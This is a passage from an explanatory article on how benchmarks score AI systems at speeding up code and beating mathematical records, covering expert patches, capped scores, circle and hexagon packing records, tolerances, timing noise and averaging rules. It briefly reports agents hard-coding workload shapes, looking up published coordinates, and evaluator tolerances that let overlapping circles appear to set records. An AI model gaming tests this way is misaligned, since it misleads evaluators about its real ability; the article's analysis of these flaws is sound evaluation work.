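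Chen and colleagues then checked whether any of ten public entries had matched the expert on each task. They used only 450 tasks from the two benchmarks, those where the expert's patch still met the benchmark's rules when rerun on four types of machine. At least one entry matched or beat the expert on 384 of them, or 85%. This count is generous, because no single model did so well. On the other 66 tasks, the best patch usually came close, with a median of 85% of the expert's speedup in GSO and 88% in SWE-fficiency. About half of these patches used the same broad type of optimization as the expert's, but often applied it less fully.

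Both leaderboards score a single attempt, whereas a search framework can try many patches, limited by the time it takes to build and test a large library. DuoDiscover, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2026, aims to reduce this time. According to *Arbor* (2026), it looks for faster substitute evaluators as well as for things to optimize, and it scores candidates 22 times faster than the real evaluation does on repository benchmarks. A search like this is far more likely to beat an expert's patch than a single attempt is, so its speedup ratio does not belong in the same ranking as the scores above.

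### Why an expert's patch is not a ceiling

A patch shows how much one developer sped up the code on one occasion. Developers usually stop when the code is fast enough for whoever complained, and they may not measure how much faster it could be. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Davis, 2026) examined 1,130 pull requests about performance by people and 1,130 by AI agents. Among those that reported any check of the change, about half gave no performance figure. This is only indirect evidence about GSO and SWE-fficiency, whose designers measured every patch themselves, but it suggests that many developers do not try to gain the last few percent.

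A faster patch can also be harder to maintain. One SWE-fficiency task concerns a pandas function that turns a column of data into a dictionary. The expert made a small, tidy change and got a speedup of 1.38. GPT-5 mini wrote a special fast path and got 1.98, a speedup ratio of 1.43 relative to the expert. Ma and colleagues use this patch as an example of edits that are harder to maintain. It still scores higher than the expert's change, because the score depends only on speed and on passing the tests. Maintainers may judge such patches differently. In Davis's sample, they accepted 73.3% of the human pull requests and 54.4% of the agents', although those figures do not show how often maintainability was the reason.

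A third reason is that the developer may have been writing for users whose workloads the benchmark does not time. Ma and colleagues found agents that hard-coded the workload's array shapes or data types, which made that workload much faster but would not have helped with slightly different inputs. A developer could have done this too, but had good reason not to.

*Arbor* describes a case where timing one routine alone was misleading. The paper's system, also called Arbor, uses agents to speed up the software that runs language models on graphics chips. One of its rewrites made a routine twice as fast and produced identical output. But under realistic traffic, the software as a whole handled 38% less work, because a later step had been tuned for the old routine's wider output.

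Experts sometimes optimize hard for speed and still leave room for improvement. In its main experiments, *Arbor* started from configurations that the chip's vendor had already optimized. The agents improved the trade-off between total output and response speed by 40% to 193% on six language models. These figures come from the best of several long runs on each model. The largest gain came from changing both the routines and how the work was split between chips. Someone at the vendor might have found the same combination with more time.

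If a model's patch beats an expert's and is correct and maintainable, the library's users still get a faster library. But the result doesn't show that the model is a better engineer than the developer, who might have written a faster patch after seeing the same workload and being told to beat 4 seconds.

The comparison favours the expert in one way. Ma and colleagues wrote each workload to bring out the gain from the expert's patch, and they dropped the pull request if the gain was too small to measure. A model that speeds up another part of the library gets no credit unless the workload uses that part.

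### When the answer is already public

The experts' patches, the discussions about them and the later versions of the libraries are all on GitHub. SWE-fficiency's newest pull requests date from March 2025, and GSO came out in May 2025. The training data of models released in 2026 probably extends past both dates. A model that matches the expert may therefore be reproducing a solution from its training data, at least in part.

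A model that does much better than the human patch cannot simply be repeating it, as Shetty and colleagues argue, but it could still start from the remembered patch and add a shortcut of its own. In GSO, repeating the patch would be enough, because a model only has to reach 95% of the human speed.

Remembering the experts' patches does not seem to have helped the early models much. They often edited different functions from the experts, which suggests they were not copying. Shetty and colleagues also gave o4-mini written plans, based on the developer's actual patch, that described the strategy and the changes to make in each file. Its success rate with one attempt still reached only 5.7%, because it usually could not write the code the plans described.

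That result may not hold for newer models. A model that writes low-level code well can benefit much more from a partly remembered plan, so the same amount of leaked information could matter more in 2026 than it did in 2025. Using patches written after a model's training data ends would fix this, but a fixed set of tasks from 2025 can't provide them for today's top-ranked models.

### Scores that stop at the expert

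If an expert's patch is not a ceiling, it matters what a benchmark does with programs that go beyond it. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfCodeBench*, chose to stop counting there. Their benchmark has 1,854 tasks in six programming languages, each with a slow baseline and a faster reference program that a human expert wrote or inspired. A correct program gets the score

$$\frac{T_{\text{baseline}} - T_{\text{model}}}{T_{\text{baseline}} - T_{\text{reference}}},$$

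where $T$ is the running time. Anything below 0 counts as 0, anything above 1 counts as 1, and an incorrect program gets 0. Apart from these limits, this is the same calculation as the gap-closing ratio in *OptiArena*, with running times in place of game scores.

In the sorting example, the baseline takes 10 seconds and the reference takes 4. The three rules score the same programs as follows.

| New program's time | GSO's rule | Speedup ratio | PerfCodeBench's score |
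|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s, unchanged | Failure | 0.40 | 0 |
| 7 s | Failure | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| 4 s | Success | 1 | 1 |
| 2 s | Success | 2 | 1 |

PerfCodeBench's score has a more natural zero than the speedup ratio, because an unchanged program scores 0. A 7-second program also gets credit for closing half of the gap, which GSO's rule ignores. But because the score is capped, the 4-second and 2-second programs score the same, even though the first only matches the expert and the second is twice as fast. Without the cap, the 2-second program would score 8/6, or about 1.33.

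Jing and colleagues also report how often a model's program is at least as fast as the reference. GPT-5 has the highest rate, 61.6%, and an average capped score of 74.0%. GPT-5.4 has a rate of 51.8% and an average capped score of 66.3%. Neither measure distinguishes a program that is 1% faster than the reference from one that is ten times as fast.

The percentages also cover only the tasks that Jing and colleagues call comparable, although the published formula divides by all 1,854 tasks. Qwen3.6-27B wrote correct code for only 4.3% of all tasks, yet its program is at least as fast as the reference in 39.6% of the cases counted. The comparable tasks evidently differ from model to model. GPT-5.4 wrote correct code for 71.3% of all tasks and GPT-5 for 61.8%, so GPT-5's lead may partly come from a different set of tasks.

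A cap keeps one extreme ratio from outweighing hundreds of failures, as it could in an ordinary average. Expert speedups in SWE-fficiency go as high as 249,000. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem without a cap by using a harmonic mean, which limits how much a large ratio can raise the overall score. If a model has a ratio of 1 on one task and 10 on another, the harmonic mean is 1.82. Raising the 10 to 1,000 increases the mean only to just under 2, though the individual ratios still show the larger gain.

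Ma and colleagues chose an uncapped ratio so that the benchmark would stay useful after models had overtaken the experts. Chen and colleagues think stronger reference programs may also become necessary. Models have already produced some. On many tasks, the fastest correct patch now comes from a public entry, and a benchmark designer could make that patch the new target.

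## Using the best published value as the target

Mathematical problems rarely come with an expert's patch to beat. A typical task is a packing problem, where the goal is to fit shapes into a container in the best way, and the target is the best published value. Any better value is an improvement by definition, but how hard it was to find depends on how good the published value was, which can't be judged from the value alone.

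### Proved, best-known and neglected values

One packing problem is to place $n$ squares, without overlap, inside a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their side lengths is as large as possible. For 16 squares, the maximum is exactly 4. A 4×4 grid reaches it, and no packing can exceed it because the areas add up to at most 1, which limits the sum of the side lengths to $\sqrt{16}$. A benchmark target above 4 would therefore be impossible to reach.

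For 17 squares, the best-known value is also 4, but the areas only rule out sums above $\sqrt{17}$, or about 4.12. Georgiev and colleagues cite a proof that 4 is the maximum if every square's sides are parallel to the container's, but the proof does not cover tilted squares. AlphaEvolve matched the best-known value for 17 squares and for six other numbers up to 50. A benchmark that requires an improvement would count the result for 17 squares as a failure, whether AlphaEvolve missed a better tilted arrangement or 4 is the true maximum and no improvement was possible.

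Other values are easy to beat because few people have tried. In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) looked at packing equal circles into an ellipse of the smallest possible area. The standard list of results, on Erich Friedman's packing website, had gained no new entries since 2007. General-purpose software reproduced every entry and improved two of them, by about 1% for 9 circles and 0.3% for 15. The long gap since 2007 therefore didn't mean that these two entries were close to perfect.

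### Twenty-six circles in a square

Most systems in this field report a result for packing 26 circles of any size into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Before 2025, the value to beat was 2.634, from Friedman's list, which gives three decimals and no coordinates. That figure could stand for anything from 2.6335 to just under 2.635, depending on whether it was rounded or truncated.

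Several groups have since raised the value, including the software company FICO, which sells the optimization program Xpress, and Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) in *ThetaEvolve*, whose evolutionary code search can also train the model while the search runs. The July 2025 value below comes from *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*, a record table that Eckard Specht maintains on Packomania.

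| Date | Result | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Friedman's list | 2.634 |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 2.63586276 |
| June 2025 | FICO's Xpress | 2.63591551 |
| July 2025 | Yiping Wang, with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve | 2.63597739 |
| November 2025 | ThetaEvolve | 2.63598308 |

AlphaEvolve improved on the old value by roughly 0.001 to 0.002. Later work has added a total of 0.00012, less than 0.005%. Some of these tiny steps still involve a different packing. AlphaEvolve's arrangement and the one from July 2025 are symmetrical, while ThetaEvolve's is not.

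Even a specialist record table can be months behind. Packomania's table went offline in 2012 and returned in July 2026, at first listing 2.63597739 as the record for 26 circles. Three days later Specht found a packing worth 2.63598308 and called it a surprise, although Wang and colleagues had reported that value eight months earlier. Packomania now credits the record to Haowei Lin, who had published it in mid-July.

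Benchmark targets go out of date in the same way. *SeaEvo* (April 2026) gives the target as 2.635 and attributes it to AlphaEvolve. A packing that scores 2.6352 would meet that target, even though it is worse than the one AlphaEvolve found. *EvoX* (February 2026) reports that its system matched or exceeded AlphaEvolve on circle packing within 100 iterations. The comparison between the two systems is fair, but other groups had already beaten AlphaEvolve's result eight months earlier.

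A model may also be able to look the answer up. *EvoDuet* (2026) describes a system that searches the web while it works on a problem. For the 26 circles, it searched for a file with the published centres and radii so that the next program could use that solution directly. Matching the record this way doesn't show that a system can find a packing itself. To show that, it would have to beat the record or work without web access, and its model's training data would have to end before the coordinates appeared.

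### The same problems in a standard solver

FICO's result took no new algorithm. Its team wrote the problem down as a set of formulas and gave them to Xpress. Circle $i$ has its centre at $(x_i, y_i)$ and radius $r_i$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the centres of circles $i$ and $j$. The task is to maximise $\sum r_i$ under three conditions:

$$r_i \le x_i \le 1 - r_i, \qquad r_i \le y_i \le 1 - r_i, \qquad d_{ij} \ge r_i + r_j.$$

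The first two constraints keep each circle inside the square, and the third keeps every pair of circles apart. With 26 circles, there are 78 unknowns and 325 pairs. Xpress and SCIP, an open-source alternative, are global solvers. They divide the possible solutions into regions, calculate a limit on how good a solution in each region could be, and discard the regions that cannot beat the best solution found so far. They can also run many quick local searches from random starting points.

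Zuse Institute Berlin announced the first results of its work with FICO weeks after AlphaEvolve's results appeared. The joint team extended its results in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, January 2026). The paper covers circle packing, hexagon packing, and placing points to minimize the ratio of the largest distance between any two points to the smallest.

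| Problem | Better is | AlphaEvolve | Solver | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63592 | 0.002% |
| 32 circles in a square | Higher | 2.93794 | 2.93957 | 0.06% |
| 16 points in a plane, squared distance ratio | Lower | 12.889266 | 12.889247 | 0.0002% |
| 14 points in space, squared distance ratio | Lower | 4.165850 | 4.165784 | 0.002% |
| 11 hexagons in a hexagon | Lower | 3.93010 | 3.92485 | 0.13% |
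| 12 hexagons in a hexagon | Lower | 3.94192 | 3.94165 | 0.007% |

FICO has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the solutions passed Google DeepMind's published checking code. According to the January paper, the solvers needed only seconds or minutes. A typical run in the May follow-up took longer, with up to 5,000 seconds of local searches and then up to 10,000 seconds of global search, for a maximum of about four hours on one processor thread.

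These results suggest that AlphaEvolve's targets were easier than they had seemed. If existing software could beat 2.634 and then AlphaEvolve's own value, the old record had stood partly because nobody had run that software on the problem. Timo Berthold and Imre Pólik, who took part in the work at FICO, write in INFORMS's *What GenAI Taught Us About the Future of Global Optimization* (2026) that the outcome surprised them. If the solver's developers did not expect this, a benchmark designer could hardly have known that the targets were so weak.

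AlphaEvolve's results were still real improvements, and they came first. The solver team tried these problems because AlphaEvolve had drawn attention to them, and the team already knew that better solutions existed. It also chose problems that fit into a few lines of formulas, so its success is weak evidence about the rest of AlphaEvolve's problems. OpenEvolve improved on the solver's packing of 26 circles the following month.

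### Old records

In Packomania's table, old records tend to be weak for larger numbers of circles. David Cantrell posted packings for up to 100 circles on an internet forum in 2011 and 2012. In August 2026 he still held every record for 2 to 23 circles, but only four of the 50 records for 50 to 99 circles. More circles can be arranged in many more ways, and the early searches evidently missed many of the better arrangements. Most of the replacements came within a few weeks of the table returning. Everett Dutton, who works at the solver company Gurobi, sent 26 improvements in one batch.

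The record for 27 circles had stood since 2011. Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) describes how an agent built on Claude wrote a program that raised the record from 2.685350 to 2.685979. The program searches only for the positions of the centres, because once these are fixed, a standard method gives the best possible radii exactly. Cognizant's team then tested every version of the program that the agent had written, running each one 50 times. The first version, which had cost about $2.48, already found the new packing in 10% of its runs.

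In 2026, a few dollars were enough to beat a 15-year-old record. The record may still have been hard to beat in 2011, when computers were slower and no model could write the program. But a record's age shows how hard it is to beat only if people kept trying.

### How much room is left

Global solvers are supposed to prove how good a solution is as well as find it. For the circle packings, the proofs are weak. Without help, the solvers start from the limit $n/2$, which is 13 for 26 circles, because no radius can exceed one half. Berthold and colleagues got a much better limit by adding a fact about areas. The circles' areas add up to at most 1, so

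$$\sum r_i \le \sqrt{n \sum r_i^2} \le \sqrt{\frac{n}{\pi}},$$

which is about 2.877 for 26 circles.

*A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (Agarwal, August 2026) proved a limit of 2.71692. The proof divides the square into 26 polygons, each with one circle inside it. Each circle leaves some of its polygon uncovered, and it leaves more uncovered when the polygon has fewer sides. Euler's formula for networks drawn on a flat surface shows that the polygons have fewer than six sides on average, so a certain amount of area must be left uncovered, which lowers the limit on the radii.

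The gap between the best-known packing and the proved limit is now 0.081, which is about 3% of the packing's value and about 670 times the total improvement since AlphaEvolve. A packing with a value of 2.70 would be very surprising, but nobody has ruled it out. ThetaEvolve, Specht's program and Cognizant's agent all ended at 2.63598308, which is some evidence that it may be the maximum. The evidence is not strong, because methods that rely on local searches from many starting points could all miss the same better packing.

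### When two values count as equal

With differences this small, the verdict can depend on how close two values must be to count as a tie. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, used a standard Python function, numpy.isclose, with its default settings. It treats $a$ and $b$ as equal if

$$|a - b| \le 10^{-8} + 10^{-5} \times |b|.$$

The second term makes up nearly all of the margin, so the margin is about 0.001% of the value. In the 16-point problem, the paper's table gives a squared ratio of 12.88926 for AlphaEvolve and 12.88923 for ShinkaEvolve, another evolutionary code search. The difference of 0.00003 is smaller than the margin of 0.00013, so they tie. For 26 circles, AlphaEvolve's value is 2.63586 and ShinkaEvolve's is 2.63598. The difference of 0.00012 is larger than the margin of 0.000026, so ShinkaEvolve wins.

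A different margin would change these verdicts.

| Values | Margin 0.01% | Margin 0.001% (default) | Margin 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.88926 and 12.88923 | Tie | Tie | Different |
| 2.63586 and 2.63598 | Tie | Different | Different |
| 2.635977 and 2.635983 | Tie | Tie | Different |

The last row compares the records of July and November 2025 for 26 circles. Under the default settings, ThetaEvolve's record would have counted as a tie, although its packing was new. None of these margins is the correct one, but the designer has to fix the margin beforehand, because a researcher who sets it after seeing the results can choose who wins.

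The choice also affects the published summary. Gideoni and colleagues count AlphaEvolve as matching or beating ShinkaEvolve on 7 of 9 problems. Using the rounded scores in their table, the count is 8 if the two distance values tie and 7 if they do not. Their count of 7 therefore seems to treat the two values as different, even though their own rule makes them equal.

Sometimes the published value is too imprecise for any margin to help. In the January paper, Berthold and colleagues write that they may have improved other circle packings but could not tell, because the published records give only three decimal places.

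### Overlaps too small to see

A second tolerance applies before any comparison, when the evaluator checks whether a packing is valid. OpenEvolve's evaluator allows circles to overlap, or to stick out of the square, by up to 0.000001, while AlphaEvolve's allows no overlap.

An overlap of that size is too small to see in a drawing but large enough to affect the ranking. If every radius in a valid packing grows by 0.0000005, touching circles overlap by exactly the permitted amount. The sum of the 26 radii then rises by 0.000013, more than twice the difference between the records of July and November 2025. A program could therefore appear to set a record just by making circles overlap as much as the tolerance allows.

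Wang and colleagues used OpenEvolve's looser rule during their search, so they checked whether their result depended on it. Shrinking all 26 radii by 0.000001 removes any overlap the rule allowed and lowers the sum by 0.000026. The reduced sum was still higher than AlphaEvolve's.

Solvers have the same problem. They usually accept solutions that break a condition by about one part in a million, and Berthold and colleagues observe that solvers tend to use this tolerance to get a better score. In their May paper, they set a stricter tolerance of $10^{-8}$, tightened the conditions so that a solution that slightly broke them would still meet the original ones, and then adjusted each solution with high-precision arithmetic. The final check allows no violation, but it uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds to about 16 digits.

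Agarwal's check of the 26-circle record avoids rounding by treating the 50-decimal coordinates as exact fractions. It confirms 429 conditions, four for each circle and one for each pair. The sum of the radii, 2.635983084917…, matches the November 2025 value to all eight decimals that Wang and colleagues published.

### Hexagon records that moved again

Hexagon packing shows how quickly a target can become outdated. The task is to fit $n$ hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible hexagon. The solvers had improved AlphaEvolve's result for 11 hexagons more than its result on any other problem in the January paper.

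In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) then beat the solvers with another evolutionary code search. Their model writes three functions instead of a complete search program. One creates a starting arrangement, one improves an arrangement, and one randomly perturbs it. A fixed loop alternates between perturbing and improving, and keeps a new arrangement only if it is at least as good as the old one. They evolved the functions on 11 hexagons and reused them for other numbers of hexagons. In a second version, a human expert made three small changes to the code, such as replacing the optimization routine it called.

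| Hexagons | Earlier human record | AlphaEvolve | Solvers | ImprovEvolve | ImprovEvolve with human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.9434 | 3.9301 | 3.9249 | 3.9245 | 3.9245 |
| 12 | 4.0000 | 3.9419 | 3.9417 | 3.9416 | 3.9416 |
| 14 | 4.2724 | – | 4.2690 | 4.2724 | 4.2690 |
| 15 | 4.4541 | – | 4.4477 | 4.4473 | 4.4473 |
| 16 | 4.5363 | – | 4.5279 | 4.5275 | 4.5275 |
| 17 | 4.6188 | – | 4.614 | 4.6188 | 4.6136 |
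| 23 | 5.4286 | – | 5.413 | 5.4848 | 5.4000 |

The numbers are the side lengths of the outer hexagon, so lower is better. Without human edits, ImprovEvolve beat the solvers for 11, 12, 15 and 16 hexagons. Kravatskiy and colleagues also list 14, 17 and 23 as new records for the edited version. For 14, the edited version and the solvers have the same value to four decimals, so any improvement is too small to appear in the table. For 17 and 23, the unedited program did not even beat the earlier human record, and the new records came from the expert's changes.

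The list of human records itself showed that two of them were weak targets. The record for 12 hexagons was 4.0000, the same as for 13, so it was no better than removing one hexagon from the packing of 13. The record for 17 was the same as for 18 and 19. AlphaEvolve's improvement for 12 hexagons, from 4.0000 to 3.9419, is the larger of its two in the table, but it was also measured against the weaker record.

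For 11 hexagons, the successive improvements were about 0.013, 0.005 and 0.0004. The shrinking steps could mean that the record is close to the optimum, or that the latest searches keep refining the same kind of arrangement, since ImprovEvolve's best packing resembles AlphaEvolve's. ImprovEvolve also found a quite different packing with a side of 3.9269, so good solutions exist in more than one form. Comparing areas shows only that the side must be at least $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.317, and the current record is 18% above that.

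### What a target should record

A target given only as "2.635" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge a result. A full entry for the 26 circles could look like this.

| Item | Entry as of August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Value | 2.635983084917, the sum of the radii; higher is better |
| Source | Coordinates from Agarwal; Packomania credits the record to Haowei Lin |
| Date | Value reported in November 2025, exact check in August 2026 |
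| Precision | 50 decimals, with no overlap allowed |
| Effort already spent | Human searches by 2012; several evolutionary code searches and global solvers since May 2025 |
| Proved bound | No packing can exceed 2.71692 |

The designer should also state how close two values must be to count as a tie. Under that rule, a system that reaches 2.63598308 has matched a packing whose coordinates are public. A system that claims 2.72 has either made an error or found a gap in the evaluator.

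The effort already put into each problem is the hardest item to fill in, because people seldom publish searches that found nothing. Benchmark designers can add some effort of their own by running a standard solver on each problem for a few hours before release. If the solver finds a better value than the published one, that value should be the target.

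## Timing programs reliably and averaging the speedups

Running times vary from run to run, unlike the score of a 26-circle packing, so a measured speedup has to be larger than this variation to show that a program is faster. A benchmark also combines the speedups from many tasks into one score, and the choice of average can change which model ranks first.

### Why one program takes different times

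An operating system switches each processor core between programs, so a program under test may have to wait. Programs on other cores compete with it for access to memory. The processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast store close to the core. A program's first run has to fetch its data from slower main memory, and later runs may be faster because some of it is already in the cache.

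A speedup also depends on the hardware and the surrounding software. A newer processor may be much better at one kind of calculation and only slightly better at another, so the speedup can change when the program moves to a new machine. A new compiler or library version, or different settings, can also change it. Liu and colleagues kept the source code of GROMACS, the molecular simulation program, the same and changed only how they built and ran it. Its speedup over the baseline ranged from 0.29 to 2.12.

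Running a program many times averages out the interruptions, but it doesn't show how the program would run on another computer, even one of the same model. In *AutoTuneBench*, Chen (2026) tested a setting in the software that runs language models. On one machine, the setting cut a task's time from 3,608 to 3,073 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.174. On a second machine with the same hardware, the speedup over that machine's own baseline was only 1.005.

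### Keeping the noise down

Ma and colleagues run each SWE-fficiency task in a container, which packages the program with fixed versions of everything it needs. They build the containers beforehand, so nothing is installed during timing. Each task has four virtual processor cores to itself and its own share of memory, and the software that manages the containers runs on separate cores.

Other benchmarks focus on how to repeat the measurement. For HPCAgent-Bench, Budanaz and colleagues run each program once as a warm-up and then usually time it five times on each of four inputs. They compare medians because one interrupted run hardly affects the median of five. If a statistical test doesn't support a difference, they set the speedup to 1. *SWE-Opt* (2026) instead warms programs up until their times settle, then times them for 5 to 12 rounds until the result is precise enough. Liu and colleagues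 alternate between timing the baseline and the new program, so that a slow spell on the machine affects both.

One can check such a procedure by timing a program against itself, which should give a speedup of exactly 1. When Liu and colleagues did this on three tasks, the results were within 2% of 1. A later check of all 32 unmodified programs gave a wider range, from 0.923 to 1.017, with a median of 0.999. The largest error was for the genome assembly program ABySS, which appeared about 8% slower than itself. An error of that size could explain a drop from 10 seconds to 9.8, but not the sorting routine's drop to 7.

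Liu and colleagues also evaluated 173 finished programs from two agents twice more, without changing the programs. A typical program's speedup varied by about 3%. Ten programs passed the correctness checks once and failed once, mostly because their numerical errors were close to the permitted limit. Together, these effects shift an agent's overall score by about 1.5 points. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 49.2% and GPT-6 Astra 47.2%, so measurement noise alone could explain the gap, even without the randomness in each agent's search.

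Ma and colleagues evaluated the same SWE-fficiency patches three times and report that the overall scores varied by less than 0.5%. This suggests that timing noise has little effect on the overall score, but an average over 498 tasks can be steady even when individual results vary. The scores in this check also differ from the published results for the same three models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 0.048 in the check and 0.024 in the main results, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.008 and 0.041, which reverses their order. Timing noise can't explain differences that large, but the check may have used other patches or an earlier version of the scoring.

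The 0.5% and 2% figures come from repeated measurements on fixed hardware, so they don't measure how much a speedup would change on a different machine.

### Tests that finish too quickly

Timing noise is the biggest problem when the real difference in speed is small or the test is too short to reveal it. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined four benchmarks of short Python functions. Each of the 1,538 tasks has a standard solution and one that the benchmark presents as faster. Two of the benchmarks, EffiBench and Mercury, time each program only once.

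Le and colleagues ran both solutions to each task 30 times. The supposedly faster one was significantly faster on only 94 of 1,538 tasks (6.1%). Even that count may be too high, because a test at the usual 5% level can flag up to 77 of 1,538 pairs by chance when the solutions are equally fast.

They then read the code for 308 of the remaining tasks. In 99 of them, the "faster" solution contained no meaningful improvement; one only reordered its conditions. The other 209 had a change that should have helped, such as a better algorithm, but the test inputs were too small to show it. When $n$ is 4, algorithms that take $n^2$ and $n^3$ steps both finish within microseconds. Le and colleagues had language models write more demanding tests for 1,345 tasks where the original tests had shown no difference, and about a quarter of those tasks then showed a significant speedup. A benchmark with inputs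 this small can therefore miss real improvements as well as report false ones.

### Experts' speedups on other machines

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether the experts' patches in three benchmarks, GSO, SWE-fficiency and SWE-Perf, still make the code faster on other machines. SWE-Perf has 140 tasks from nine code repositories. It measures speed with the projects' own unit tests, the small checks developers write to make sure code works.

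They ran all 740 patches on four types of Google Cloud machine with Intel or AMD processors, which Google had introduced between 2019 and 2025. All four had 64 virtual cores and 256 GB of memory. Each patch ran in three rounds on each type, which makes 12 replays. Chen and colleagues first asked whether the patch beat the original code in every replay. They then applied the rule that each benchmark's designers had used to select their tasks:

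- GSO requires every performance test to run at least 1.2 times as fast, or 1.1 times for some tasks with few tests.
- SWE-Perf requires a statistically supported gain of more than 5%.
- SWE-fficiency requires the time saved to be more than twice the standard deviation of the new running times.

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Ran properly in every replay | 98 | 138 | 498 |
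| Faster than the original code in every replay | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Met the benchmark's own rule in every replay | 39 (38%) | 11 (8%) | 411 (83%) |
| Median change in running time | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Typical variation between replays, in percentage points | 3.81 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

SWE-Perf had the least noisy measurements but was by far the least stable, because its patches save so little time. For 101 of the 138 tasks that ran, the median change was within five percentage points of zero, so a small shift in timing could turn a gain into a loss. The figure of 0.03% somewhat understates the patches' effect, because SWE-Perf's measure counts only the part of a gain that has statistical support. Even so, matching the expert on most SWE-Perf tasks is very weak evidence of a model's skill, because leaving the code unchanged could be enough.

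Most of GSO's patches still worked, even though its 39 out of 102 also looks alarming. The expert's patch was faster in every replay on 91 tasks, and it typically cut the running time by more than half. GSO's rule is hard to meet 12 times in a row because every test has to meet it each time. If a task had ten tests and each had a 99% chance of passing in any one replay, independently of the others, the chance of passing all 120 times would be about 30%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their requirement may exclude usable tasks. Four GSO tasks failed for other reasons, such as a missing data file or a processor instruction that some of the machines lacked.

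SWE-fficiency held up best, but 87 of its tasks still failed the benchmark's own rule at least once. On 28 of those, the expert's patch was slower than the original code in at least one replay. These failures had not been visible in the overall score, which was stable on one machine. The study covers only one cloud provider and machines of equal size, so results could differ on a laptop or a much smaller server.

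HPCAgent-Bench offers some evidence about programs written by models rather than patches written by experts. When Budanaz and colleagues moved the agents' C programs to the 72-core computer, they had to leave out the 29% that used instructions specific to the first machine's processor. Of the rest, 99% still gave correct results, and the routines with the largest speedups on one machine were mostly the same on the other (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order).

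### Three kinds of average

Even with perfect timing, the ranking of two models can depend on the average. Suppose that model A has speedup ratios of 1, 1 and 0.1 on three tasks, so it matches the expert twice and falls far short once. Model B has 0.4 on all three. For $n$ scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the three common averages are

$$\text{arithmetic} = \frac{1}{n}\sum x_i, \qquad \text{geometric} = \left(\prod x_i\right)^{1/n}, \qquad \text{harmonic} = \frac{n}{\sum 1/x_i}.$$

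| Model | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Model A wins under the first two averages and loses under the third.

If the expert's programs take one second each, the harmonic mean of a model's speedups is the expert's total time divided by the model's. Model A's programs take 1, 1 and 10 seconds, or 12 in total, so they are 3/12 = 0.25 times as fast as the expert's overall. Model B's take 7.5 seconds in total, which gives 3/7.5 = 0.4. Someone who has to run all three programs would therefore prefer model B, while someone who wants to know how often a model can match an expert would prefer model A.

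With the geometric mean, a program that is twice as fast and one that is half as fast cancel out. Unlike the other two averages, the geometric mean also guarantees that the ranking of models stays the same if a designer replaces the baseline on some tasks, because every model's mean changes by the same factor.

Under SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean, a task with the minimum ratio of 0.001 adds 1,000 to the sum in the denominator, while a task on which the model matches the expert adds 1. Chen and colleagues calculated that the ten worst of the 498 tasks contributed between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum for the eight models they compared.

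Claude Opus 4.5's worst task, with a ratio of 0.00134, made up 33.6% of its sum of reciprocals and lowered its overall score from about 0.34 to 0.225. A ratio this low can come from missing one large speedup, which leaves the user with the original program, rather than from making the code hundreds of times slower. A failed patch counts as no change, so if the expert made the code 750 times as fast, the model would get 1/750, or 0.00133.

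Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores with a minimum ratio of 0.5 per task, so that no task could add more than 2 to the sum. Six of the eight models changed rank. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third, GPT-5 fell from second to fifth, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first with a score of 0.952. They use this result to show that the ranking depends on how much one bad task can lower a model's score. They don't recommend 0.5 as the right minimum, and its clear drawback is that it gives the same credit for ratios of 0.4 and 0.01.

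The scoring rule explains only part of the disagreement between the benchmarks. Some models evidently also do relatively better on one benchmark's tasks than on the other's. GSO and SWE-fficiency rank 9 of the 28 possible pairs of the eight models in opposite orders. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's pass-or-fail rule to both benchmarks, the number fell to 6, but it rose to 11 when they applied SWE-fficiency's rule to both.

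### Failed tasks, time saved and thresholds

A broken program has no meaningful speedup, so the benchmark's designer has to decide how to score it. In an invented example with three programs, agent A makes the first 100 times as fast, leaves the second's speed unchanged and breaks the third. Agent B makes all three twice as fast.

| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean over solved tasks only | 10 | 2 |
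| Geometric mean, with a failure counted as a speedup of 1 | 4.6 | 2 |
| Average share of time saved, with a failure counted as 0 | 33% | 50% |
| Share of tasks with a speedup of at least 1.0 | 67% | 100% |

HPCAgent-Bench uses the first rule, which can give an agent a higher score for failing. Agent A would drop from 10 to 4.6 if its third program were correct but no faster. Budanaz and colleagues therefore report the success rate next to the speedup, and they compare two setups only on the tasks that both solved. A reader who looks only at the speedup could still prefer an agent that breaks every difficult program.

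Accelerate Bench uses the third rule. Under it, raising a speedup from 10 to 100 adds only 0.09 to a task's score, while doubling the speed of an unimproved program adds 0.5. This rule is closely related to the harmonic mean. If $B_i$ is the baseline's time on task $i$, $T_i$ is the new program's time and $H$ is the harmonic mean of the speedups $B_i/T_i$, then

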